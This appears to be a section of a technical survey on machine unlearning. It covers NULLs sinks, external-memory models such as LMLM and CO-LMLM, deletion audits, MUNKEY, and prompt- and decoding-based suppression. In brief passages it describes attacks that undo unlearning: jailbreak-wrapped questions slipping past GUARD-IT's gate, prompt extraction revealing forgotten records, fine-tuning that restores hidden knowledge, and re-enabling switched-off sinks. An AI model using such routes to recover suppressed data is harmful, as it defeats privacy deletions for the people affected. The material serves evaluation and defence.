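A model may stop giving the right answer to a question and still find it more likely than the wrong ones. The truth ratio, the main measure in the NULLs experiments on Wikipedia, is meant to detect this. It comes from a test by Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, which uses questions about 200 invented authors. In the form where a higher value means more knowledge, it is

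$$\text{truth ratio}=\frac{P(\tilde a\mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}P(\hat a_i\mid q)^{1/|\hat a_i|}}$$

Here $q$ is the question, $\tilde a$ is a paraphrase of the correct answer, and $\hat a_1$ to $\hat a_n$ are wrong answers with similar wording. The exponents include each answer's token count to make short and long answers comparable. Maini and colleagues used five wrong answers and put them on top of the fraction, so in their version a lower value means more knowledge. NULLs uses the version above.

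Suppose the correct answer has four tokens and a probability of 0.0016. Its score is the fourth root of this, 0.2. If the wrong answers' scores average 0.05, the truth ratio is 4, so the correct answer scores clearly higher. If its score falls to 0.05 after the deletion, the ratio is 1 and it no longer scores higher than the wrong answers.

The truth ratio is good at detecting whether a model has trained on certain facts. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 measures on 30 models trained on a set of facts and 30 trained without them. The truth ratio separated the two groups best, with an AUC of 0.95. But it scored only 0.43 out of 1 in a relearning test, because models that seemed to have forgotten the facts often recovered them faster than a retrained model could learn them. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026)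 found almost the same AUC, but a relearning score of just 0.23 using a version that also penalizes a model for recovering too slowly.

How much a model appears to have forgotten also depends on how the correct answer is worded. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (Cho, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) applied gradient ascent to a language model and scored its forgetting by comparing its truth ratios with those of a retrained model. The best possible score is 0. The model scored −5 with paraphrased answers and −31 with the original wording, and it could still recite some of the original answers in full. A truth ratio that matches retraining is therefore useful evidence of forgetting, but it does not rule out verbatim recall or fast relearning.

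### Deleting single Wikipedia articles

For the Wikipedia test, the researchers sorted the facts in the target articles into the same three groups as in the example of the withdrawn newspaper article: unique, shared and inferred. A retrained model lacks the unique facts but still gets the shared and inferred facts right.

They measured the average truth ratio for each group in three conditions: with the article's own sinks active, with the sinks of the most similar other article active instead, and in a model trained without the target articles. Replacing the article's sinks eliminated the unique facts, as retraining did, and preserved the shared and inferred ones. The last two groups matter because suppressing the whole topic would also remove the unique facts. However, a close match on average over many facts does not guarantee that every article's details are gone. The deletion is also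 approximate, because the backbone trained on the target articles.

The researchers then varied the size of the pool in models trained on a quarter of Wikipedia. Masks overlap more in a smaller pool, so more of the other articles interfered with each article's sinks, and the models retained less about the article even with the right sinks active. As the pool shrank, the gap between switching off an article's sinks and retraining also grew slightly, which suggests that a little more of the article had leaked into the backbone.

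Giving each article more sinks, while keeping the overlap the same, increased the model's knowledge. The average truth ratio with the right sinks active rose from about 1 with 50 sinks to about 5.8 with 250. Adding sinks had no consistent effect on what remained after the researchers switched the sinks off. But keeping the overlap constant requires a larger pool, and at the main model's level of overlap, 250 sinks per article would need a pool of 20,000.

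The design does not seem to make the model less capable at this size. With a billion parameters, it knew about as much about random Wikipedia articles as an ordinary transformer did. Accuracy on four general tests was also similar:

| Test | NULLs (%) | Ordinary model (%) | Guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science) | 42.8 | 43.4 | 25 |
| Winogrande (resolving pronouns) | 53.0 | 51.0 | 50 |
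| PIQA (everyday physics) | 64.3 | 64.5 | 50 |
| SciQ (science) | 63.9 | 63.1 | 25 |

The average was 56.0% for NULLs and 55.5% for the ordinary model, a difference well within the margin of error. But both models scored close to chance on Winogrande, so that test could hardly have shown a loss.

### Deleting the Harry Potter books

In a second study, researchers deleted a much larger source and also tested attacks. They trained another billion-parameter model on 3.8 billion tokens of ordinary web text and the seven Harry Potter books. They grouped the web text into 5,000 topic clusters, each with its own sinks, and treated the books as one more cluster. For comparison, they trained a model of the same size on the web text alone.

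With the books' sinks active, the model predicted text from the books better than the retrained model did and had a higher truth ratio on 200 fill-in-the-blank questions about them. With the sinks of the next-closest cluster active instead, it matched the retrained model on both measures. Given the opening words of the first book, the model with the books' sinks produced text that mentioned Hogwarts and Madame Maxime, while the model without them produced text about a city council approving an offer.

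The researchers then searched for prompts that would make the model reproduce passages from the books, using an algorithm that adjusts a prompt token by token. They measured success by dividing the length of each passage by the length of the shortest prompt that produced it. If a 10-token prompt produces a 40-token passage, the ratio is 4, and the model must have supplied much of the text itself. With the books' sinks switched off, the ratios were similar to the retrained model's.

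The last attack was a relearning test. The researchers fine-tuned the models on part of the books and measured the loss on held-out passages. NULLs with the books' sinks off relearned at almost the same rate as the retrained model. An ordinary transformer trained to forget the books with NPO recovered within 10 fine-tuning steps.

This is much stronger evidence than the truth ratio alone, but it comes from a model with about 5,000 sources. The reported attacks did not target individual articles in the Wikipedia model, where 6 million sources use the same pool. NPO was also a fairly weak competitor, scoring 0.15 in the overall ranking by Dorna and colleagues, compared with 0.53 for SimNPO and 0.52 for RMU. The relearning test also leaves the books' sinks off, but an attacker who has all the weights and knows the mask could switch them back on.

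### The cost of permanent deletion

To remove an article's contribution from the stored sinks, an operator has to set those sinks to zero permanently. The reported experiments instead activated another source's sinks, which leaves the deleted source's sinks unchanged in the model.

Permanent deletion would gradually use up the pool. Zeroing one article's 100 sinks disables 1.25% of the 8,000. If masks are random, the share that still works after $n$ deletions is

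$$\left(1-\frac{100}{8000}\right)^n$$

After 10 deletions, 88% of the pool would be left, falling to 50% after 55, 28% after 100 and 1% after about 370.

Whether this matters depends on how many deletion requests arrive. At the rate Bourtoule and colleagues cite, one request per million records, 6 million articles would lead to roughly six requests, which would disable 7% of the pool. But 55 deletions are fewer than one article in 100,000, and a single publisher could disable almost all the sinks by withdrawing a few hundred articles.

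Every remaining article would lose sinks at the same average rate. After 55 deletions, a typical article would have about 50 of its 100 left. Models trained with 50 sinks per article had an average truth ratio of only about 1, so the model might lose most of the specific facts from the remaining articles. The comparison is rough, because a model that loses half its sinks after training may behave differently from one trained with half as many.

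A larger pool of sinks would slow the loss. With 100 sinks per article, keeping half the pool after 1,000 deletions would require about 144,000 sinks, 18 times as many as in the Wikipedia model. Leaving the sinks inactive avoids the loss entirely, but it only suppresses the articles' influence without removing it.

### Choosing the right sinks for a prompt

During training, each passage is labeled with the article it comes from. A user's prompt has no such label, so the program has to infer which source it matches. For each source, NULLs stores an embedding, which is the average of the internal representations of the tokens in that source's training text. The program computes an embedding for the prompt and activates the sinks of the source whose embedding points in the most similar direction.

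The list of embeddings can become very large. If each embedding contained 1,000 numbers, 6 million articles would need 6 billion numbers, six times as many as the model has parameters. The embeddings come from the articles, so complete deletion would also mean removing the withdrawn article's embedding.

A prompt activates only one source's sinks, even if the question involves several sources. Working out which of two obscure chemists was born first may require details from both of their articles, but the program will choose only one. The researchers leave such questions to future work. When they tested knowledge with an article's sinks on, they activated the right sinks directly, so the results do not show how often the search would find the right article among 6 million.

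### Choices that training makes permanent

How the developer divides the training data into sources determines which deletions are possible later. Removing a publisher's whole archive is easier if the archive is one source, but removing a single document requires that document to be its own source. Even one source per article may be too coarse for removing one contributor's text. *OriginBlame* (2026), which traces training text to individual contributors, found that selecting every page a contributor worked on also includes text by co-authors. The NULLs experiments used only articles and topic clusters as sources, and every deletion request matched one of them.

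Post-training, the further training that turns a language model into a useful assistant, might also move some of an article's details into the backbone if it changes the backbone while the article's sinks are active. Switching off the sinks would then no longer affect those details. The researchers did not test this. They suggest adding a penalty during post-training to preserve the separation, and extending the method to data first used in post-training.

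They did not test models with substantially more than a billion parameters either. In the 2025 experiments, the separation reduced general performance less in larger models than in smaller ones, which is encouraging. But those models had at most 1.7 billion parameters, and the experiments aimed to stop them from reciting repeated text, not to delete one source among millions.

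## Keeping facts in an external memory that can be edited

In Memorization Sinks and NULLs, an article's details stay inside the model's weights, and erasing them permanently disables neurons that other articles need. Externalization avoids this by keeping the details in a separate memory. The developer trains the model to look facts up there and designs the training to limit how much of them it stores in its weights. The developer can then delete a fact by deleting its entry in the memory.

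### Why ordinary retrieval is not enough

Many chatbots already use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search program finds passages related to the user's question and adds them to the prompt. But the model has usually also been trained in the ordinary way, often on much of the same material. If a newspaper withdraws an article, the operator can delete it from the search index so that it no longer appears in prompts, but the model's weights still contain whatever it learned from the article during training.

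Developers therefore have to start moving facts into the external memory before training. They decide which parts of the text count as facts, put them in the memory, and change the loss so that training does not reward the model for memorizing them.

### Limited Memory Language Models

Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) built language models this way in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*. They later changed "Large" to "Limited", and the usual abbreviation is LMLM. Their example is a sentence that gives Napoleon's date of birth, birthplace and mother's name. Knowing that people have mothers and birthplaces is useful in many contexts, so this knowledge belongs in the weights. His date of birth is useful only in texts about him, so it can go in a database.

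The database stores each fact as an entity, a relation and a value, such as (Napoleon, birth date) → August 15, 1769. To fill it, the researchers proceeded as follows:

1. GPT-4o annotated a small sample of passages, inserting a lookup wherever the text states a fact.
2. Another model removed bad lookups. GPT-4o had seen each whole passage, so it sometimes asked for things that nobody could anticipate from the preceding words. The filter discarded lookups whose entity or relation was among the 10% hardest to predict.
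3. A model with 8 billion parameters learned from the cleaned sample and annotated about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. This produced a database of 54.6 million facts.

An annotated sentence looks roughly like this: "Napoleon was born on [look up Napoleon, birth date: August 15, 1769] August 15, 1769." The LMLM trains on such text with the usual loss, except that the loss skips the values inside the brackets:

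$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\sum_{t\notin V}\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ is all the tokens before it, and $V$ is the set of positions that contain returned values (plus the marker that closes each lookup). The date appears again after the bracket, where it does count towards the loss, but by then the model can copy it from the text just before. Once the model has learned to copy, it makes little error on the date, so there is little training signal to store the date in the weights.

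When the finished model answers a user, it produces a lookup marker followed by an entity and a relation. The program pauses the model and compares this query with the stored entries, using embeddings so that "date of birth" can match "birth date". If the closest entry has a similarity of at least 0.6, the program inserts that entry's value and the model continues writing. Otherwise, the program inserts "unknown".

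The largest LMLM had 382 million parameters. When it wrote short biographies, a trusted source supported 31.9% of its claims, compared with 14.0% for an ordinary model trained on the same text. Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, scored 34.0%. On general language tests, the LMLM and the ordinary model did equally well.

Zhao and colleagues also tested the LMLM with the database switched off. Its biography score fell to 12.8%, slightly below the ordinary model's. On T-REx, which asks for the missing last word of a factual statement, its score fell from 58.1% to 38.5%, while the ordinary model scored 52.0%. The LMLM had evidently memorized less than the ordinary model, but its score was still well above zero. Some missing words are easy to guess, such as a person's nationality after a Japanese name, and the test cannot distinguish guesses from memorized facts. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge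 that some factual knowledge remains in the weights.

### Deleting invented authors

They tested deletion on TOFU, the benchmark that introduced the truth ratio. It contains 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. Because the authors do not exist, a model can only have learned about them from the TOFU text, and researchers can produce a retrained model with little compute by fine-tuning the same starting model on only the authors not chosen for deletion.

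TOFU has two main scores. Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test that compares how the model after deletion and the retrained model perform on the forget set. A value above 0.05 means the test found no clear difference. Model utility averages answer quality, the probability of the correct answers and the truth ratio on questions about the remaining authors, real authors and general world facts.

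Zhao and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on annotated Wikipedia text to use lookups, then fine-tuned it on annotated TOFU profiles. The forget set was 5% of the data, or ten authors. Deleting those authors' entries from the external memory raised forget quality above 0.05 without reducing utility, and it required no further training or access to the retain set. NPO, the post-hoc method described earlier, lost some utility and damaged the model's answers about authors it was supposed to remember.

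This setting favours an external memory because GPT-4o annotated all 4,000 questions and answers, and the experiment assumed that the database captured everything in them. A real training set would contain facts that the annotation missed. The p-value is also fairly weak evidence, since a test can fail to find a difference that exists. Zhao and colleagues also warn that the LMLM's truth ratios and answer probabilities are not directly comparable with those of other methods, because its probabilities come from annotated text.

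### Free-text facts and queries without words

Entries made up of an entity, a relation and a value suit encyclopedia articles better than most other writing. *CO-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a successor from July, lets any short stretch of text count as a fact. It extracted about 240 million facts from Wikipedia, compared with about 145 million for a version of the relational design that the researchers rebuilt and ran on the same text. Adding a large collection of educational web pages brought the new design's total to about 2.2 billion.

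When the model needs a fact, it now produces a marker instead of writing a query in words. The program uses the model's hidden state at that marker (its internal list of numbers for that position) as the query. This vector can reflect all the text so far, whereas a written query contains only a few words.

Training has to make these vectors useful for search. The annotation pairs every fact with a question that it answers, and the model computes a vector for the question too. An additional loss pulls the fact's vector $f_i$ towards the vector $q_i$ of its own question and away from the other questions in the batch:

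$$\ell_i=-\log\frac{\exp(f_i\cdot q_i/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(f_i\cdot q_k/\tau)}$$

The constant $\tau$ is 0.07, which magnifies small differences in similarity. If a fact has a similarity of 0.8 to its own question and 0.5 to the only other question in the batch, the fraction is 0.986 and the loss is close to zero. The full method also applies the same loss in the other direction, from questions to facts. Two passages that require the same fact should end up with similar vectors, so a new passage can match an entry that came from an old one.

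Forming a query this way took about 2.2 milliseconds. A version that wrote out a question first took 28.6 milliseconds and gave fewer correct answers. Feldman and colleagues repeated the TOFU test with the new design and again reached a forget quality above 0.05 without losing utility.

They also compared externalization with ordinary retrieval. The table shows the percentage of questions that models with 360 million parameters answered correctly after training on the web pages and Wikipedia. PopQA contains questions about obscure subjects, and SimpleQA contains deliberately difficult questions with short answers.

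| Model | TriviaQA | PopQA | SimpleQA | T-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 18.6 | 18.9 | 1.3 | 50.5 |
| Ordinary model with retrieved passages | 42.5 | 33.9 | 15.3 | 86.4 |
| CO-LMLM | 36.9 | 50.6 | 21.7 | 54.5 |
| CO-LMLM with the database off | 9.2 | 17.3 | 0.5 | 33.3 |

Retrieved passages helped more on TriviaQA and T-REx, and the fact database helped more on the other two tests. For deletion, the important measure is how much the model can still answer without its external store. The ordinary model without its passages answers 18.6% of the TriviaQA questions from its weights, and CO-LMLM without its database answers half as many.

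The evidence is weaker for obscure subjects. On PopQA, CO-LMLM without its database scored almost as well as the ordinary model, perhaps because neither had memorized much and both were mostly guessing. It did better than the ordinary model at writing biographies (16.2% against 11.9%). These averages are also weak evidence of whether any particular fact has stayed in the weights.

Every entry in the new memory is linked to its source document. An operator could find and delete all the entries from the withdrawn newspaper article, and keep the entries about the regulator's fine that came from other newspapers. However, the stored vectors come from the model's hidden states, which change during fine-tuning. Feldman and colleagues leave open how to adapt the memory when a developer trains the model further.

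### An audit of deleted facts

If a model still gives the right answer after an operator has deleted the fact, there are two possible reasons. The model may have the fact in its weights, or the lookup may have found it in another entry. A score like forget quality cannot tell these apart. Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, published an audit in July that can. They took the released LMLM with 382 million parameters and asked it the same questions with the database in three states:

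- **FULL:** the fact is in the database and lookups work.
- **DEL-ON:** the fact is gone but lookups still work.
- **DEL-OFF:** the fact is gone and lookups are disabled.

For a fact $f$ with the correct answer $o$, let $Y(f,c)$ be the model's answer in state $c$. The audit defines parametric leakage $L$ and retrieval-mediated correctness $R$ as

$$L(f)=\mathbb{1}\left[Y(f,\text{DEL-OFF})=o\right]$$

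$$R(f)=\mathbb{1}\left[Y(f,\text{DEL-ON})=o \text{ and } Y(f,\text{DEL-OFF})\neq o\right]$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Leakage means that the model can answer without any lookup. Retrieval-mediated correctness means that it needs a lookup, even though the fact itself is no longer there to find.

Raeesi and Roed deleted 2,038 entries from the released database and twelve small ones about countries, politicians and sports. With each entry, they also removed every other entry that stated the same fact using different names for its subject, relation or value, and then confirmed that none was left. They asked about each deleted fact in six ways, such as a direct question or an unfinished sentence, and counted each way as a separate deletion, for a total of 12,228.

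Leakage was 0.11%, or about 14 of the 12,228 cases. The share of correct answers that survived through the database was larger and depended on what else it contained:

| Database | Other entries it contains | Correct before deletion (%) | Correct after deletion, $L+R$ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released LMLM | Facts from Wikipedia | about 46 | 0.7 |
| Base | None beyond the plain facts | about 33 | 3.7 |
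| Alias | The facts under alternative names only | about 33 | 6.2 |
| Collision | Similar facts with different answers | about 46 | 7.2 |
| Noise | Differently worded facts with the same answer | about 33 | 13.6 |

How Raeesi and Roed phrased the question mattered much less. After the facts were deleted, the rate ranged only from 6.1% to 9.9% across the six phrasings, although some had worked far better than others before the deletion.

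A deleted fact can come back through a related entry that remains in the database. One of the country databases contained both (United States, capital) → Washington, D.C., and (Government of United States, seat of government) → Washington, D.C. The deletion removed the first entry but kept the second, because the second entry's subject and relation are not just alternative names for those in the first. When the model then looked up the capital of the United States, the nearest remaining entry was the seat of government, and the model answered "Washington, D.C." In the Collision version, the nearest entry was (United States, largest city) → New York City, and the model gave New York as the capital.

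The 13.6% for the Noise databases is an average of very different results. In the country database, between 23% and 46% of the answers survived, depending on the phrasing. Almost none survived in the politician database, but the model had not answered correctly there even before the deletion. The same was true of two of the sports databases. These three databases account for almost a quarter of all the deletions, and they lower the averages without providing evidence of forgetting.

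The leakage figure of 0.11% may understate how much the weights contain. A model of the same size and design completed 38.5% of the T-REx statements with its database off. T-REx is an easier test, because it accepts the right word anywhere among the first five and includes many easy guesses, while the audit required an exact answer. In the audit, a disabled lookup also returned "unknown", and a model that has learned to copy whatever a lookup returns may not answer from its weights. The audit shows that this model rarely produces a deleted fact in normal use, but someone who fine-tuned it, or prompted it so that it did not attempt a lookup, might recover more.

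Some of the surviving answers may come from a setting in the audit that made the program return the closest entry, instead of "unknown", when no entry was similar enough to the query. In a database of 100 to 240 facts, the closest entry may have the right value by coincidence, for example because two countries use the same currency. A test on the much larger released database produced only 4 correct answers in 600 attempts, but it covered just 100 of the database's 54.6 million facts.

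Raeesi and Roed suggest two repairs but have not tested them. The operator could delete every entry whose similarity to the unwanted one exceeds a threshold, though a low threshold might also remove facts that should stay, such as which city is the largest in the United States. Alternatively, the database could store different wordings of a fact as pointers to a single record.

An answer that survives deletion is a failure if the request was to remove a fact, as in the audit, but not necessarily if it was to remove a piece of data. An operator who has to stop a model from revealing someone's address must remove every entry that leads to it. If the operator only has to withdraw one article, a neighbouring entry from another newspaper should stay, even if the model can still answer from it.

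### MUNKEY: a memory for images

An image classifier can memorize individual pictures, even though it has no sentences to extract facts from. MUNKEY, an image classifier by Laguna and colleagues, tries to move this memorization into an external memory with one entry per training image. Each entry has a key and a token. The key is a list of numbers that a frozen image encoder computes from the picture, and it serves only to find the entry. The token is another list of numbers, learned during training, that can hold whatever helps the model classify that picture.

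The classifier is a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and processes them as a sequence. MUNKEY adds the image's token to this sequence as though it were one more patch. Training adjusts the token and the shared weights together.

On its own, this arrangement would let the model memorize pictures in the shared weights without using the tokens, or rely on the tokens so heavily that it never learns to interpret images. Laguna and colleagues discourage both with pathway dropout, which randomly hides one of the two inputs during training so that the model has to learn to work from either one alone. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, they hid the image 10% of the time and the token 30% of the time, but never both at once.

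A new image has no token of its own. MUNKEY computes its key, finds the four training images with the most similar keys, and makes a prediction with each of their tokens. The final answer is a weighted average in which neighbour $j$ has the weight

$$w_j=\frac{\exp(s_j/\tau)}{\sum_l \exp(s_l/\tau)}$$

where $s_j$ is the similarity of its key and $\tau$ is again 0.07. To prepare the model for this, training replaces an image's own token with a mixture of its neighbours' tokens a fifth of the time. It does not adjust the neighbours' tokens in these cases, so one picture cannot leave its details in another picture's entry.

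When someone submits a picture from the training set, its own key matches perfectly, with a similarity of 1. If the other three neighbours each have a similarity of 0.8, the formula gives the picture's own token 85% of the weight. After the operator deletes the picture's entry, the model has to rely on other pictures' entries, as it would for any new picture.

Laguna and colleagues compared MUNKEY after deletion with a MUNKEY model retrained without the deleted images. They averaged the differences on four measures: accuracy on test images, retained images and deleted images, and the success of a membership inference attack. After they deleted 10% of the training images, the average gap was 0.56 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.27 on DermaMNIST, a set of photographs of skin diseases. The best of ten post-hoc methods, each compared with its own retrained model, had gaps of 2.71 and 2.93. When they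 deleted only 2% of the skin photographs, MUNKEY's gap was just slightly smaller than that of the best post-hoc method (1.57 against 1.61).

On CIFAR-100, the average gap from the retrained model across four measures was 2.15 points, but this average hides larger gaps in the two measures that matter most for forgetting. Accuracy on test and retained images was nearly the same as the retrained model's. Accuracy on the deleted images, however, was 80.8% instead of 76.1%, and the membership attack had an AUC of 0.533 instead of 0.499, so some influence of the deleted images was still detectable.

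That influence presumably came from the shared weights, which trained on every image. To check this, the researchers removed the token input and tested the rest of the network (the backbone) alone. Accuracy dropped, so the memory had been contributing, and the membership attack scored close to 0.5, the level of guessing. This is encouraging, but it only rules out traces of the training images that this one attack can detect from the model's outputs.

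Deletion took too little time to register, while the post-hoc methods took between 106 and 1,941 seconds on CIFAR-10. Each training pass took about 2% longer than for an ordinary vision transformer, and the memory for 50,000 images needed only about 24 megabytes. The program as implemented sets the similarity of a deleted entry to minus infinity, so the search can never select it. This only suppresses the entry, because its key and token remain in storage until the operator erases them.

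As with the frozen networks in earlier sections, deletion does not remove the influence of the encoder's own training data, which was ImageNet in the main experiments. Laguna and colleagues also tested an encoder trained on a held-out fifth of the same dataset, which no deletion request could involve, and report that the method still worked.

### One entry per person

Someone who asks to be forgotten may appear in many images. *Memory-Coupled Unlearning for Data-Absent Identity Forgetting*, from October 2026, describes a memory with one entry per person instead of one per image. The entry, called a prototype, combines the features that the trained model computes from all of that person's images. The model may do something other than recognize people, such as estimate their age group.

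The memory is a modern Hopfield network, which returns a mixture of all stored prototypes, weighted by their similarity to the current image. One small network adapts this mixture for the main model, and another controls how strongly the result affects the prediction.

When a person withdraws, the operator deletes the prototype. Unlike in MUNKEY, the operator then trains the main model and the memory components further, using the retained data and one additional photograph of each person to be forgotten. "Data-absent" in the title means that this step does not need the person's original photographs, but it does need the rest of the training set. The procedure was up to 54.8 times faster than retraining, not counting the time needed to prepare the prototypes.

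The additional training is needed because the main model had already learned from the person's photographs before the memory existed. The paper does not claim that the procedure removes all of this information. It also treats the prototypes as sensitive because they come directly from people's faces. An operator who adopts the method therefore has a new store of personal data to protect.

### What stays in the weights

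External memories work best for details that fit into a short entry, such as a date of birth. A columnist's style does not fit, because it consists of many small choices spread over thousands of sentences, and neither do skills such as solving equations or constructing an argument. Even an LMLM has to learn style and skills from the training text in the ordinary way. If one publisher supplied most of the examples, deleting that publisher's facts would not remove its influence on the model's writing.

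The model also keeps the wording around a fact. In the sentence about Napoleon, the loss skips only the returned value, so the model trains normally on "Napoleon was born on". With enough repetition, it could memorize a withdrawn article's sentences, except for the facts stored externally. In the relational version, the entity and relation in each query also count towards the loss. A model might therefore learn that a certain person has a "criminal conviction" to look up, and it could still attempt this lookup after the operator deletes the answer.

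Zhao and colleagues limited their database to simple facts about entities because it is unclear how to store more complicated knowledge. They worry that a looser format, such as free-form questions and answers, would lead the annotating model to invent facts. Feldman and colleagues reduced this risk by marking facts as exact stretches of the original text. This also made more kinds of facts removable, but each entry is still a short phrase.

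The annotation also misses some facts that would fit. Feldman and colleagues checked the opening passages of 25 Wikipedia articles, mostly with the help of another language model, and found 723 facts, of which their annotators had overlooked 19, or 2.6%. If the rate is similar in the rest of Wikipedia, the annotators missed roughly 6 million mentions of facts there. The model trains on these as ordinary text.

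Feldman and colleagues count annotation errors as another way for facts to enter the weights, since the model reads the questions in the annotations during training. In 16 of 790 annotations, the question gave away information it should have left out. One asked which position a scientist had held "before becoming a reader", which reveals the later promotion.

An operator may discover an overlooked fact only when the model repeats it to a user. The memory has no entry for that fact to delete, so the operator can only filter the model's answers, correct its weights, or annotate the text again and retrain.

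## Suppressing data at inference while the weights stay the same

An operator who finds an unwanted fact in the weights can filter it out of the answers within minutes, but this suppresses the fact without removing it. The distinction depends on what someone could recover if they had a copy of everything the operator stores (the weights, any external memory, the settings) and could run any program on it. The operator has removed the forget set's influence if this person could learn no more about that data than from a model retrained without it. If users get different answers but this person could still recover the influence, the operator has only suppressed it.

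Keeping an article's neurons in NULLs on disk but switched off is therefore suppression, while destroying a FlexOlmo expert's file and every backup removes what that file held. Telling a model in the prompt not to mention a whistleblower's name is also suppression, but a weak kind, because the neurons that encode the name still take part in computing every answer and the instruction may itself contain the name.

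A method that leaves the weights alone can't remove anything from them, so *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) classes such methods as "behavioral suppression". They can change the prompt, the output probabilities, the model's internal representations or the finished text. Changing the weights does not guarantee removal either, as Xu and colleagues point out. When Jin and colleagues fine-tuned models on unrelated text, much of the hazardous knowledge that RMU had hidden came back.

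### Forgetting through the prompt

*In-Context Unlearning* (Pawelczyk, Neel and Lakkaraju, 2023) used language models fine-tuned to classify texts, such as film reviews labelled positive or negative. Every prompt starts with the records to be forgotten, each with a wrong label. Two to six other training records follow with their correct labels, and the user's text comes last. The wrong labels lower the model's confidence on the forgotten records, ideally to that of a model that never saw them. The correct examples keep the confidence from dropping too far. With only two correct examples, a membership inference attack recognized a forgotten record more easily than before (AUC 0.67 instead of 0.58).

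The method has no trigger, because the operator adds the same records to every query. In tests of 1 to 20 deletions on a model with 1.1 billion parameters, it resisted the attack better than gradient ascent did in 14 of 16 comparisons, but question answering suffered more. After 10 deletions, the attack's detection rate at a 1% false alarm rate fell from 2.5% to 1.4%, where guessing gives 1%. Accuracy fell from 72% to 60%, a large loss for a small drop in detection.

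Each deletion lengthens the prompt and slows every answer, and Pawelczyk and colleagues consider large deletion requests infeasible. The operator also has to keep the forgotten records in readable form, and a user who tricks the system into revealing its prompt would see them all.

Takashiro, Kojima and colleagues (2024), in *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not*, first tried simply instructing models to forget something. None of the models replied "forgot" as required, but they also got every unrelated question wrong, so they may just have failed to follow the answer format. The researchers then fine-tuned the models once to reply "forgot" when the answer to a question appears between two markers in the prompt. New requests to forget need no further training. On questions similar to those used in training, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model withheld the answer 85% of the time when it should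 have and answered 80% of the unrelated questions correctly.

Takashiro and colleagues converted the internal state at each layer into a prediction, as if that layer were the last. When a model was asked where the Eiffel Tower is, with "Paris" between the markers, "Paris" still appeared in the middle layers, and "forgot" replaced it only at the final layer. They conclude that the models "pretend to forget". The Eiffel Tower example is clearer than the typical case, since on average fewer than one layer per question had the correct answer as its top prediction.

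### Correcting the output probabilities

A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. Merchant and Levy (2026), in *Divergence Decoding*, adjust the scores with the help of two small models. One of them, $p$, has trained on the forget set and the other, $q$, has not. The difference between them serves as an estimate of how retraining would change the large model:

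$$\hat\ell = \ell_{\text{large}} + \alpha\,(\ell_q-\ell_p)$$

Here $\ell$ stands for a model's scores and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. The correction multiplies the large model's probability for each token by $(q/p)^\alpha$, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the large model gives a whistleblower's name a probability of 80% and all other continuations 20%. If $p$ gives the name 60% and $q$ gives it 10%, the corrected probability at $\alpha=1$ is 23%.

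This method doesn't need a trigger either, because the correction is close to zero wherever the small models agree. But the small models can also disagree for reasons unrelated to the data being suppressed. *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* (2025) describes a large model that writes a list of stock recommendations in one format while the small models predict another. The differences between the small models' scores can then become noise.

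The method clearly beat earlier ones on TOFU. On MUSE, a benchmark that includes news articles, it was slightly better at forgetting knowledge but less effective against verbatim recall. For verbatim text, Merchant and Levy suggest replacing the small models with simple tables of three-word sequences, which take almost no compute to run. These tables did surprisingly well on some MUSE tests but failed almost completely on TOFU.

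If the large model has $N$ parameters and each small one has $n$, the extra computation per token is about $2n/N$ of the large model's. Two models with 1 billion parameters add 25% to the computation for an 8-billion-parameter model but only 2.5% for an 80-billion-parameter model. The delay was usually below 0.1% in tests on servers with eight GPUs. But the operator has to store a second model, $p$, that has learned the forget set.

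Other methods vary this design. One described in *SoK* subtracts the scores of a single assistant model trained to remember the forget set and forget everything else. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (November 2026) uses a deletion assistant and a compensation assistant, each with its own adjustable strength. *Inference-time Unlearning Using Conformal Prediction* (2026) uses a verifier to check each answer instead of changing the probabilities. Each answer that fails requires another round of generation.

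### Steering internal representations

*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga and colleagues, 2026) introduces GUARD-IT, a method that changes the model's hidden state partway through the computation. Before any queries arrive, GUARD-IT clusters the forget set by topic. For each cluster, it stores the average embedding of the texts and the average hidden state they produce at one early layer.

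At each query, a small text encoder computes the query's embedding. If this has a similarity of at least 0.55 to any cluster's average, the gate opens. The program then takes the stored hidden state for that cluster and removes the part it shares with retained text. This leaves a forget direction $\hat v$, which the program subtracts from the model's current hidden state $h$ before restoring the original length:

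$$h'=(h-\alpha\hat v)\,\frac{\|h\|}{\|h-\alpha\hat v\|}$$

For a hidden state $h=(3,4)$, a forget direction $\hat v=(0,5)$ and $\alpha=0.2$, subtracting $\alpha\hat v$ from $h$ gives $(3,3)$. Rescaling this to the original length of 5 gives about $(3.54, 3.54)$. The hidden state now points further from the forget direction, and keeping its length the same avoids disturbing later layers.

The gate is essential, because applying one direction to every query reduced the utility score of a 1-billion-parameter model to zero. The turn matters too. In a control experiment, Turani and colleagues kept the gate but replaced the turn with a refusal instruction added to the prompt. A forget-quality score above 0.05 passes. For 1% of the TOFU data, the score was 0.003 with the instruction and 0.77 with GUARD-IT. For 5% of the data, GUARD-IT scored 0.0014 and failed.

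The gate opened for 1% of unrelated questions and 86% of questions about the forget set. The other 14% of forget-set questions went to the unmodified model. The gate opened for 74% of forget-set questions when the researchers wrapped them in jailbreak prompts (text meant to get around a model's restrictions). When the gate did open, the model became less confident about forgotten records than about records it had never seen, which lowered the AUC of four of the five membership attacks to about 0.25. An attacker who expects this can reverse the guesses and reach an AUC of about 0.75.

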